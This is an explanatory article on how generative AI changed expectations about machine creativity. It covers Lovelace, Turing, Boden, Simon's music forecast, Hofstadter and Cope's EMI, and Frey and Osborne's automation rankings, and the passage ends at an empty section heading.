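# AI in creative work and how it changed expectations of what machines can do

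## Why creative work was expected to be hard for machines

Generative models are programs that learn patterns from many examples and produce new items resembling them. Between 2021 and 2026, they became able to make pictures, songs and prose that many people cannot tell from human work. For most of the history of computing, people had used art, music and storytelling as standard examples of what machines would do last, or never. The change led researchers, forecasters and the public to revise their expectations of artificial intelligence (AI).

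People had reasons to expect creative work to be hard for machines, some better than others. They were already arguing about whether machines could compose music a century before the first working digital computer, and both optimists and doubters made mistakes.

### Models and forecasts

A large language model is a generative model of text that developers train to predict the next word, or part of a word, from the text before it. It writes by repeatedly making a prediction and adding it to the passage. A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description. Many of these models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. The user's written instruction to either kind of model is called a prompt. The models' abilities come from the examples and training procedure that developers choose, not from hand-written rules for writing poems or making pictures.

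A forecaster's 50% year for an event is the year by which they think it is as likely as not to have happened. Someone whose 50% year for a machine-written opera is 2040 thinks there is an even chance it will come later. An opera in 2030 would not by itself prove the forecaster wrong, because they may well have given some probability to earlier years.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so that about seven in ten of the events they give a 70% chance occur. Measuring calibration requires many forecasts with stated probabilities. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a person half of whose predictions come true. This person was about as well calibrated as possible if they claimed 50% confidence in each prediction, but grossly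 overconfident if they claimed 90%. Most old predictions about AI came with no probability, so nobody can tell whether the people who made them were well calibrated or overconfident.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer, programmed with punched cards, that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Lovelace saw that the engine could operate on things other than numbers. She reasoned that if someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in its notation, it could produce "elaborate and scientific pieces of music of any degree of complexity or extent". Bodleian Libraries' *Ada Lovelace and the Analytical Engine* (2018) sets this passage beside her more famous remark that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She added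 that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Lovelace's two statements are consistent because she accepted that the machine might produce music but credited the people who supplied the rules with originating it. She also warned in the same note that people first overrate a remarkable new thing, then undervalue it when they find it falls short of their expectations.

Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace a century later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which introduced the Turing test. In this game, an interrogator types questions to two hidden players, a human and a machine, and has to decide which is which. A machine can win without artistic talent. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the player declines, saying he never could write poetry.

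Turing began his reply to Lovelace by agreeing with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her view reflected the evidence of her day and did not rule out machines that could do more. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital computer, including one that learns, if such a computer is possible.

Turing then took up two variants of the objection. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked in return how anyone can be certain that their own original work is more than the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known principles. The second is that a machine can never surprise us. Turing answered from experience: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." They did so because he had not properly worked out what they would do. He thought that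 philosophers and mathematicians miss this because they assume that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences.

This only partly answers Lovelace. Any device can surprise a person who calculates carelessly, and Turing expected his critic to say that the creative act belonged to the person who felt the surprise. He replied that the same act is needed whether the surprise comes from a man, a book or a machine, and took the argument no further. But his narrower point holds: people can specify a process completely and still not foresee what it will produce. This is much harder to foresee with a large language model than it was with the machines of 1950. Developers order the training, in Lovelace's sense, but cannot predict from those orders what poem a given prompt will produce.

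Another objection concerned inner life. Turing quotes a 1949 lecture in which the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that a machine would equal the brain only if it could write a sonnet or concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols", and also knew that it had written it. Turing imagined an oral examination in which the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of the machine's sonnet. The machine replies that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep this up an easy contrivance. He may have been right, but good answers are evidence of understanding rather than of the feeling Jefferson required.

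Turing also tried to explain why people were so confident that machines would never do certain things, such as have a sense of humour, use words properly or do something really new. He observed that people usually gave no support for these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that machines in general are like this. He thought many of these machines' limits came from their very small storage capacity.

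### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Part of the trouble is that "creative" covers several different achievements. Margaret Boden, in *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, distinguished three ways AI techniques can produce new ideas. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as a poetic comparison does. Exploratory creativity works within an existing style, which Boden calls a conceptual space, to find things the style permits but nobody has yet made, such as a new fugue in the manner of Bach. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style so that previously impossible ideas become possible, as happened when composers gave up writing in a key.

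The distinction between exploring a style and transforming it makes the claim that "machines only recombine what people have already made" more precise, but still leaves it somewhat vague, because whether a work explores or transforms a style depends on which rules one takes to define the style. Music without a key breaks the rules of tonal harmony but stays well within the rules of music for twelve-note keyboards. A sceptic who says that machines will never transform a style therefore has to say which rules a machine would need to break.

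Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, held that AI can model all three kinds of creativity, in some cases with impressive results. She expected evaluation to be harder. A program can produce endless novelty by shuffling words or notes, but nearly all of it will be worthless, so someone or something has to recognise the few good results. IAI's *AI Artificial Imagination* defines creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable, and of these, value is the hardest to program. López de Mántaras Badia uses a less demanding definition, "a novel and valuable combination of known ideas", and concludes that computers can replicate creativity, which largely follows from that definition.

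Boden considered whether a computer could "really" be creative a philosophical question with no clear answer, and she did not think science could settle it. But many people, she wrote, including otherwise hard-headed scientists, doubted or flatly denied that a computer could ever be creative.

### The ten-year prediction about music

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the talk with his collaborator Allen Newell, and it was published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reproduces much of the text, including four predictions for the ten years after the speech. Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless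 the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements, and that a digital computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".

Simon told his audience that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and that a competent judge had assured him the result was aesthetically interesting. BBVA OpenMind's *Artificial Intelligence and the Arts* describes how the machine produced its best-known piece, a string quartet called the Illiac Suite. The program generated notes partly at random, using Markov chains, which are tables of probabilities for what comes next given what has just come. It then kept only the notes that satisfied rules of classical harmony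 and counterpoint. In Boden's terms, this is exploration of a style whose rules the programmers had put in by hand. The program could reject a forbidden interval, but it had no way to distinguish a dull phrase from a good one, which is the part that critics care about. Simon and Newell offered no calculation for their ten-year figure and cited only the existing programs and the speed of research up to then.

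Within months, the mathematician Richard Bellman criticized the speech in a *Letter to the Editor* (1958), which gave would-be forecasters the mock advice "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell replied in their own *Letter to the Editor* (1958). They summarized his charges as saying that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist, and answered each in turn.

Bellman was more accurate about the timing. The chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. That year, people were still looking for a program that fulfilled the prediction about music. In *Music*, a message to an internet mailing list, Gregory Sullivan (1997) reports that another reader had suggested EMI, a system by the composer David Cope. Even that reader thought EMI was best described as "computer assisted composition", though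 he allowed that it might fool some listeners.

Doubters made the opposite mistake, and it took longer to show. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. He found that few experts after that period discussed machines with general human ability as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. Many sceptics held a version of Jefferson's view that making art requires the experience of a human life. Douglas Hofstadter took that position on music in 1979, and later rankings of occupations put artists and writers among the last workers machines would replace.

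### Three claims that people run together

Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish three claims: that a machine can make a product people value, that a machine is creative, and that a machine can replace the people who do the work. Evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

Audiences, critics and buyers decide whether a product has value to them, and an experimenter can test this by showing people works without saying who or what made them. Simon and Newell's prediction about music and Lovelace's remark about elaborate pieces were both claims about the product. Lovelace made hers in the same notes in which she denied that the engine could originate anything.

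Whether a machine is creative depends on what "creative" means. If it requires felt emotion, as Jefferson's standard does, then listeners cannot establish that a machine is creative by judging its work. In a companion study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) recommended asking what machines can do rather than how they do it, because capabilities are probably easier to forecast than the technical means of reaching them. Many arguments about machine art confuse these two questions. For example, when one person points to a good picture and another replies that the program felt nothing while making it, both may be right.

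Whether machines replace people depends partly on economics. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do", and later writers have quoted this as a forecast of general human-level AI. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original and found that Simon expected people to keep many jobs, including some kinds of problem solving and services that depend on meeting face to face. Simon reasoned from comparative advantage that employers would give machines the tasks where machines' advantage over people is greatest, and people would do the rest, even tasks a machine could do. In the arts, replacement depends even less on how well machines do the work. An illustrator can lose commissions to a program whose pictures are worse but cost almost nothing, while a novelist can keep her readers even if machines write as well as she does, because the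 readers want a book by her.

The evidence since 2021 is mostly about the value of what the machines produce and what has happened to the people who used to do that work. It does much less to settle whether the machines are creative.

### How to read an old prediction

A published quotation is not always reliable evidence that someone made a prediction. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as predicting that within three to eight years there would be a machine of average human intelligence that could read Shakespeare and tell a joke. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser (2016) lists enough errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", to make the denial credible.

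A fair reading then needs to establish what the person claimed, by when, and what would have counted as failure. Turing's forecast is specific on all three points. He wrote that computers would, in about fifty years, be good enough at the imitation game that an average interrogator with five minutes for questions would tell the machine from the human at most 70 per cent of the time. An interrogator who guesses is right half the time, so a machine at the 70 per cent mark would be appreciably worse than a perfect imitator but would still deceive often. Anyone could have tested this around the year 2000 by running the game and counting the correct identifications. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century one would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted", which is far harder to score because he did not say whose contradiction mattered.

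Forecasts too vague to check are common. Muehlhauser (2019) examined one from 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no level of accuracy given that would count as reliable. Muehlhauser also examined a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which a measurement can confirm or refute.

Simon and Newell's prediction about music is more specific than most, since it gives a date and says who will judge. It doesn't specify how many critics must agree, how much value counts as considerable, or how much of the composing the programmers may do. On the loosest reading, the opinion of Simon's one competent judge had nearly fulfilled it before Simon spoke. He evidently meant more than that, since he offered it as a prediction, and on any much stricter reading it is reasonable to say the prediction failed.

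In 1972 researchers asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser (2016), 27% answered within twenty years, 32% between twenty and fifty, and 42% later than that. The researchers apparently did not ask how sure respondents were, so someone who picked "more than fifty years" may have thought an earlier date almost as likely, or out of the question.

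Predictions that a machine will never do something usually have no deadline. They can be proved wrong on the day a machine does it, but there is no date on which they can be confirmed. This gives doubters an advantage when their record is compared with that of optimists. By 1997, the forecast of critically admired computer music was thirty years overdue, while a claim that no machine would ever write such music still had not been proved wrong, regardless of which was closer to the truth.

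## Douglas Hofstadter and music composed by computer

Douglas Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who also plays the piano and composes. He published predictions about machine-made music in 1979, encountered a program that seemed to refute them in 1995, and was still revising his view of AI in 2025. Because he explained his predictions, readers can examine which of his reasons were wrong as well as whether the predictions were.

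### The predictions of 1979

Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a Pulitzer Prize-winning book about minds, formal systems and self-reference, includes a list of "Ten Questions and Speculations" about the future of AI. One question was whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. Hofstadter said no, because he thought a program able to do that would not be only a chess player. It would have general intelligence and a temperament, and it might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

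Hofstadter also asked whether a program would ever write beautiful music, and answered that one would, but not soon. He wrote that music was a language of emotions, and that a program would need emotions as complex as ours before it could write anything beautiful. It would have to make its own way through the world and feel longing, grief and weariness. He expected programs to produce forgeries before then, shallow imitations of the grammar of earlier music, but he thought grammar was a small part of musical expression. About twenty-five years later, in *Sounds Like Bach*, he quoted his harshest sentence on the subject, which called the idea that a twenty-dollar mail-order "music box" might soon turn out new Chopin or Bach "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit".

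Neither prediction has a date, so the reasons behind them are easier to test. A single beautiful piece from a program with no emotional life would refute the reason about music, whenever it appeared. The reason about chess was refuted when Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Garry Kasparov. By then Hofstadter had already changed his view of chess, though not of machines. He told the *New York Times* in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it did not. A machine could bypass the thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

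Anyone can make this move about any task that a machine masters. Hofstadter found it much harder to accept for music.

### How Cope's program worked

David Cope was a composer and music professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Pacific Standard's *Triumph of the Cyborg Composer* describes how he accepted a commission for an opera in 1980, spent the money on food and clothes for his family, and then found he could not write a note he trusted. He turned to software, hoping to build a virtual David Cope. The resulting program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI, later "Emmy"), became known for imitating other composers.

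*From Emmy to Emily Howell* (Selfridge-Field, 2013) lists the program's main steps in order, from encoding the source works to generating new ones. *David Cope and Experiments in Musical Intelligence* (Da Silva, 2003) adds an analysis of each passage's role in its phrase. Together, the two accounts give roughly the following procedure.

1. Cope gives the program a store of works by one composer in one genre, such as Chopin's mazurkas, with every note as data. The pieces need to be in the same key so that parts of one will fit parts of another.
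2. The program cuts the works into short fragments, often a single beat. With each fragment it records the notes that each voice moved to next in the original.
3. It compares the works and looks for short patterns that recur in several of them, allowing for small variations. Cope called these patterns signatures. A signature might be a favourite way of closing a phrase, and the program keeps it whole because cutting it up would destroy what listeners recognise.
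4. It labels the function of each fragment as statement, preparation, extension, antecedent or consequent, which Cope abbreviated to SPEAC. An antecedent creates an expectation and a consequent satisfies it. The label depends on context, so the same chord can have different labels in different places.
5. It builds a new piece by chaining fragments together. Each fragment must have the function that the new phrase needs at that point, and must begin on the notes to which the voices of the previous fragment were heading.

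To see how the last two steps work together, suppose the store holds two short phrases for two voices, and each fragment is one beat long.

| Fragment | Upper note over lower note | Where the voices went next | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | E over C | D over B | statement |
| A2 | D over B | C over A | extension |
| A3 | C over A | B over G | preparation |
| A4 | B over G | end of phrase | antecedent |
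| B1 | C over E | D over B | statement |
| B2 | D over B | E over C | antecedent |
| B3 | E over C | end of phrase | consequent |

The program is building a phrase from fragments of two source phrases, A and B. The new phrase must run statement, antecedent, consequent, and it starts with A1. In the source, A1's voices moved to D over B, so the next fragment must begin on those notes. A2 and B2 both do, but only B2 is an antecedent. B2's voices moved to E over C in the source, so B3, a consequent that begins on those notes, comes next. The new phrase has E–D–E in the upper voice and C–B–C in the lower. Neither source phrase contains this whole sequence, but each step from one beat to the next occurs in one of them.

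If the program matched only the notes, it would be a Markov chain like those behind the Illiac Suite, except that its probabilities would come from Chopin's music. The result would be smooth from beat to beat but would wander over the length of a page. The function labels and signatures give the music structure over longer passages. Hofstadter compared the two kinds of constraint to the two clues in a jigsaw puzzle, where a piece has to fit its neighbours and also make sense in the picture.

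Composers had used a simpler form of the idea long before computers. Da Silva describes the musical dice games of the eighteenth century, by Kirnberger, C. P. E. Bach and others, in which a table gave several interchangeable versions of each measure and players threw dice to choose among them. The composers of these games wrote the alternatives to fit together, whereas EMI had to find interchangeable fragments in music that wasn't written to be recombined.

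### The mazurka and the lecture-hall votes

In the spring of 1995, Hofstadter found an EMI mazurka in the style of Chopin in one of Cope's books. He recalls in *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer* that he knew all of Chopin's fifty or sixty mazurkas well and was certain nobody could fool him. He played the piece several times and grew more confused. It had small glitches, and he might not have accepted it as a lost work by Chopin, but he would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it. The piece seemed to him to express something. He called Cope to find out how the program worked.

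Hofstadter later wrote that EMI's principles did not sound new or even very promising, and that he would have ignored the program if he had only read about it. But its music shook him. He spent the following months lecturing about EMI around the United States and Canada, and was surprised that hardly anyone in his audiences seemed upset. In 1997 he organised a series of public symposia at Stanford on whether computers were approaching human-level creativity. One of them was about EMI, and its speakers included Cope and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Musical Composition Part 7* records that there was a two-hour concert on the second day.

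In the lectures, Hofstadter usually had his listeners vote on which of a handful of short two-voice pieces were by Bach and which were by EMI in Bach's style. They knew there was at least one of each. Typically about two thirds of the audience picked out the real Bach, and those who got it wrong were not always the less sophisticated listeners. Two thirds is less impressive than it sounds, because if listeners are choosing between two pieces, two thirds will be right even when only a third can hear the difference and the rest guess.

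The most famous vote took place at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, where the audience heard one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI. Hofstadter reports that nearly all the composition and music-theory faculty mistook EMI's mazurka for Chopin's. Kala Pierson, a student there, wrote to him that she and most of her friends had voted the same way, and that his announcement of the answer produced a gasp and then "delighted horror". Her message confirms that many students made this mistake, but Hofstadter is the only source for the faculty vote, and he gives no count.

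This is a very weak experiment. The audience judged only one pair of mazurkas, so the result may not apply to other pieces. Hofstadter knew which piece was which while he was presenting them, and people voting in the same hall can influence one another. When he first played the EMI mazurka at home, the program had supplied the notes but he supplied the timing and touch, so some of the expression he heard may have been his own.

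It is also odd that nearly all the Eastman listeners were wrong. If the two pieces had been indistinguishable, the vote should have split about evenly. Twenty people tossing coins would produce eighteen or more wrong answers only about once in five thousand attempts. So the listeners probably heard a difference and agreed on what it meant, but were mistaken. Perhaps the real mazurka was untypical. A program that assembles a piece from Chopin's most frequent habits may also match listeners' idea of Chopin better than some of his own pieces do.

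The vote supports Hofstadter's modest conclusion that people with great musical gifts and decades of training can occasionally mistake EMI's work for a human composer's, since one good case is enough to show that this can happen. Measuring how often it happens would have required many pieces and a count of the votes, as in the controlled blind tests that researchers later ran on generative models.

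### If the music was good, what was shallow?

In *Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye*, Hofstadter (2001) wrote that he might have to conclude that Chopin, music, or the human mind was a lot shallower than he had thought. He repeated these three possibilities in *Sounds Like Bach*.

Hofstadter explained that if EMI could compose piece after piece that moved him as Chopin did, he would have to reconsider everything he had heard in Chopin since childhood. He could no longer be sure that it came from a deep human source, and Chopin might have been only a very fluent craftsman. Losing all music would hardly be worse for him, since Chopin had always stood for the rest of it. The worst part, "the ultimate affront to human dignity", would be learning that a few chips could bypass nearly all of the brain's roughly hundred billion neurons and still produce the most powerful art.

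Hofstadter had long accepted that people are machines, but it troubled him that a machine thousands or millions of times simpler than a brain might be able to compose moving music. He had believed that such music was evidence of a complicated inner life in its composer. EMI cast doubt on this because nobody, including Hofstadter, thought that it felt anything.

Hofstadter also considered that EMI might have captured only the shallow layers of a composer's style and missed the deep ones. A listener who exclaims that a piece sounds like Chopin may be responding only to familiar gestures. But this explanation did not satisfy him, because he could not say where the shallow layers end, or whether musical form and musical content are really different things. After several years of thinking about his old speculations, he wrote that he still did not know what to make of them.

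One can also defend Hofstadter's 1979 claims on narrower grounds. He had predicted forgeries, and an imitation Chopin mazurka is a forgery. He had also said that programs would find no new kinds of beauty for a long time, and EMI's mazurka was beautiful in a way that Chopin had already found. His remark about the music box is much harder to defend, since EMI was producing the sort of music he had said it was shameful to expect. Whether his main reason still holds depends on how much of the feeling in the EMI mazurka came from Chopin.

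### Whose music was it?

The first objection to calling EMI creative is that it could not compose without existing works to draw on. Chopin went through the joys and sorrows that Hofstadter thought a composer needed, and EMI may have been cutting up and rearranging the music he wrote. On this view, the program is evidence that the emotion in music survives when the music is broken into small pieces. That is surprising, but it does not show that music can do without emotion.

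Cope replied that human composers also work by recombination. He said that everybody copies from everybody, and that the skill lies in how large a fragment one takes and how elegantly one joins it to the next. Da Silva similarly argues that constraints define any musical style, so composing is an algorithmic process whoever does it. Cope's argument is strongest when the fragments are small, since single beats are closer to a vocabulary, whereas eight measures lifted from a mazurka are a quotation. Hofstadter, who knew the originals, did not find the EMI mazurka in any way plagiarised. The argument works less well for the history of music as a whole, because Chopin's first mazurkas could not have been made by recombining earlier Chopin mazurkas. In Boden's terms, EMI explored styles that other people had created.

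If Cope listened to many outputs and kept the good ones, audiences were judging his selection as well as the program. Boden had expected evaluation to be the hard part of machine creativity, and a trained composer would have been doing some of it for the program.

In Cope's defence, composers discard drafts too, and musicians have long combined mechanical procedures with human taste. Da Silva describes a method that Guido d'Arezzo published around 1026 for turning any text into a melody. The user looks up each vowel in a table that offers several possible pitches, and can reject any or all of the result. Nobody credits the table with composing the melody, so the comparison makes EMI respectable as a composer's tool but does little to answer the objection to its creativity. The number of rejected pieces also matters, because the person choosing contributes far more when a program needs a thousand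 attempts to produce a good mazurka than when every second one is good.

Cope's own labour is another reason to hesitate before crediting EMI with the music. He began the program in the early 1980s, and its first pieces were amateurish. Hofstadter thought Cope had put far more work into it than most AI researchers put into any single project. Cope worked out the functions and joining rules that made the output coherent, a situation Lovelace would have recognised. A text model's developers write no such rules for poetry, so this objection has less force against the systems Hofstadter encountered next.

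### The interview of 2023

Over the following twenty years, Hofstadter watched programs beat the best Go players, improve at translation and begin to answer difficult questions in ordinary language. He was slow to change his mind. In 2022 he described the large language model GPT-3 in *The Economist* as clueless, because it answered nonsensical questions as if they made sense.

Hofstadter sounded very different a year later in Kim's *Doug Hofstadter* (2023), an interview for the podcast Getting2Alpha. He said he had grown up with computers so rigid that one typing error ruined a program, and had thought it would take hundreds of years to produce anything even remotely like a human mind. Now some of his core beliefs were collapsing, which he called "a very traumatic experience". He expected machines to eclipse people soon, though part of him thought that meant five years, part of him thought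 twenty, and part of him had no idea. He thought about it every day, and it depressed him.

Hofstadter's argument that the new systems might be thinking went back to a program he had written in the 1960s, which produced random grammatical sentences, some of them very funny. He had asked himself why the program's words had no meaning while his own did. He concluded that symbols acquire meaning when they track things in the world consistently over a long time, an idea he developed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. By that standard, he told Kim, he had to start granting meaning to much of what chatbots wrote. He said that where there is meaning there are ideas, where there are ideas there is thinking, and where there is thinking there is some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knows how far down it we are. He also mentioned a recent "proof" by ChatGPT that every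 number of the form 3n+1 is odd, a claim that fails at n = 1.

That July he published an essay in *The Atlantic* attacking GPT-4's answer to a reader who had asked it to explain, in Hofstadter's voice, why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter found the answer generic, inflated and nothing like him. The history of the book he gave Kim is full of accidents. He found a book on logic while browsing in a shop, wrote a friend a thirty-two-page letter, and typed the word "fugue" above a dialogue for fun, which gave him the idea of writing dialogues in the form of Bach's music.

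An earlier supposed machine imitation of Hofstadter's prose, *Essay in the Style of Douglas Hofstadter*, appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2009. Its abstract attributes the essay to a program called EWI that had analysed two of his books. The journal credits Hofstadter himself as the author, so the essay is poor evidence of what any program could write at the time.

Hofstadter's interview and his *Atlantic* essay are compatible, because a reader can despise a machine's writing and still be alarmed by how much it has improved in three years. In the interview he said that the systems still made too many mistakes for anyone to call them more intelligent than people, but he feared where they were heading.

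### Which belief changed

Hofstadter never thought human-level AI was impossible in principle, and he told Kim so. He held separate beliefs about the depth of art, what simple mechanisms can do, and how long progress would take, and these did not all change together.

Hofstadter's belief about art seems to have changed least. EMI had put it in doubt by the time of his 2001 essay, and the 2023 interview adds nothing on the matter, since he mentions machine poetry only in a list of goals that machines had reached. When he complains about GPT-4's imitation, he assumes that good writing comes from a particular person with a particular history, which is close to what he believed in 1979. In one respect the chatbots threaten this belief less than EMI did. EMI wrote moving music, and everyone agreed that there was nobody behind it. Hofstadter is inclined to infer from a large language model's fluent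 text that there may be something like thought behind it, which preserves the link between the work and a mind.

Hofstadter told Kim that he would never have expected depth to come out of a feed-forward network such as a large language model, in which signals pass through the layers in one direction. His surprise is a little overstated, since each word the model adds becomes part of its next input, creating a loop through the text. His conclusion, which did not depend only on the network's design, was that the human mind was perhaps "not so mysterious" or so impenetrably complex as he had imagined when writing his books. In 2001 he had listed much the same conclusion as the worst of three possibilities, and by 2023 he was close to accepting it.

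The largest change was in how soon Hofstadter expected machines to take over from people, and it accounts for most of his fear. He said that it might be all right if this happened over hundreds of years. In Horgan's *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (2025), an email interview, he described an essay he wrote around 1993 about whether our artificial successors would count as "us". He called it "Who will be we, in 2493?", changed the year to 2093 a few years later, and in 2025 was wondering whether to change it to 2033.

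Hofstadter's first change to the title moved its date four centuries earlier. He made it in the 1990s, long before large language models and at about the time he was lecturing on EMI. The title was not a forecast, though, and he told Horgan that he could not give a time frame. Asked whether ChatGPT still frightened him, he said that it did, as did the rest of today's AI, and compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and presses harder on the accelerator.

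## Forecasts that put artists and writers among the last to be automated

Two Oxford researchers, an economist and a specialist in machine learning, reached a view of machine art similar to Hofstadter's by thinking about jobs rather than music. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated how easily computer-controlled equipment could take over each of 702 American occupations. The paper became famous for its estimate that 47% of US employment was at high risk. It ranked composers, writers and painters near the low-risk end, and it closed by advising low-skill workers to acquire creative and social skills.

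### How Frey and Osborne ranked the occupations

Economists had usually expected computers to take over routine tasks, for which a programmer can write down rules. Frey and Osborne thought computers were no longer limited to such tasks, because machine learning programs could find patterns in data. They argued that engineers could already automate almost any task, given enough data, unless it involved one of three bottlenecks. These were perception and manipulation, such as handling odd-shaped objects in a cluttered room; social intelligence, such as negotiating or caring for someone; and creative intelligence, which they defined, following Boden, as the ability to produce new and valuable ideas or artefacts.

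They turned this argument into a ranking as follows.

1. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they judged that the best equipment of the day could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.
2. They described every occupation with nine numbers from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what each job requires. Three of the numbers stood for perception and manipulation and four for social intelligence. The two for creative intelligence were originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
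3. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the labels from the nine numbers.
4. They used the classifier to give all 702 occupations a probability of automation.

Frey and Osborne's Gaussian process classifier gives each occupation a score f and converts it into a probability with the formula P = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of −3.2 gives about 0.04, and a score of 4.6 gives about 0.99. The classifier assumes that occupations with similar numbers have similar scores, but not that the score rises or falls in a straight line with any of those numbers. An unlabelled occupation therefore gets its score mostly from the labelled ones it resembles. If it resembles none of them, its probability moves towards 0.5.

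To test the classifier, they trained it on a random half of the 70 labelled occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. This means that, given one occupation the researchers had labelled automatable and one they had labelled not automatable, the classifier rated the first as more automatable about 89% of the time.

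| Occupation | Probability of automation | Label given by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.015 | none |
| Fashion designers | 0.021 | not automatable |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | none |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 0.042 | none |
| Musicians and singers | 0.074 | none |
| Graphic designers | 0.082 | none |
| Technical writers | 0.89 | automatable |
| Cashiers | 0.97 | automatable |
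| Telemarketers | 0.99 | none |

The table's probabilities of automation, including the 4% for fine artists, have no date. Frey and Osborne wrote that high-risk jobs could go "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and they did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, so nobody can check how well calibrated the probabilities are. Their forecast about art is clearer in the paper's text. They expected a first wave of automation in transport, offices and factories, followed by a slowdown, and thought it unlikely that machines would take over highly creative occupations "in the next decades".

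### How the assumption about creativity entered the results

The paper contains a small economic model, which in simplified letters is

Q = (S + C)^(1−β) × N^β

Q is output, C is computers, S is labour spent on tasks that computers can do, and N is labour spent on tasks they cannot. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much output depends on N. Computers and S are interchangeable, so as computers get cheaper, workers who do S tasks lose out and workers who do N tasks gain. For example, if β is 0.5 and both S + C and N are 100, an extra unit of N adds about half a unit of output. Once cheap computers have raised S + C to 400, an extra unit of N adds about one unit. Frey and Osborne defined N as the sum of perception, creative and social tasks, so in their model creative work is by definition safe and becomes more valuable.

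The classifier is less circular because it had no built-in assumption that originality protects a job. It would have learned the opposite if the occupations labelled automatable had required more originality than the rest. Its output could also contradict the labels it was trained on. The researchers had labelled waiters as not automatable, but it gave waiters a 0.94 probability of being automatable.

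But the people who assigned the labels already believed in the three bottlenecks, and all nine numbers measured those bottlenecks. The classifier had no information on, for example, how much finished work from an occupation was available for a machine to learn from, which later mattered a great deal for illustrators and writers. The accuracy test compared the classifier's predictions with the researchers' other labels, since nobody could yet check them against actual automation. According to Frey and Osborne, the test confirmed that their judgements were systematically related to the O\*NET numbers, but consistent judgements can still be wrong about which jobs machines will take.

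The researchers did not label painters, novelists or composers directly, but the forecast put them at low risk because they resembled occupations that had been labelled safe, which included fashion designers but also lawyers and clergy. Low-risk occupations averaged 51 for originality, compared with 32 for high-risk ones. Technical writers were ranked near the high-risk end, far from writers and authors. This would make sense if machines learned to write factual prose long before imaginative prose, but large language models learned both in the same training.

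Frey and Osborne knew about Cope's EMI but still treated creativity as a bottleneck because, like Boden, they expected evaluation to be the hard part. They wrote that somebody would have to state our creative values clearly enough to encode them in a program, and that these values change over time and differ between cultures.

Frey and Osborne's own paper contains a good argument against this. They recall that two economists wrote in 2004 that it was hard to imagine finding the rules by which a driver turns left across oncoming traffic. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several cars to drive themselves. Engineers had done this without finding the rules, because a program that learns from data does not need anyone to state them. Frey and Osborne accepted this for driving, but for art they still assumed that somebody would have to write the values down. They came close to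 describing the alternative when they wrote that, to make a subtle joke, a computer would need knowledge as rich as a person's and a way of measuring how subtle the joke was.

### The reversed order

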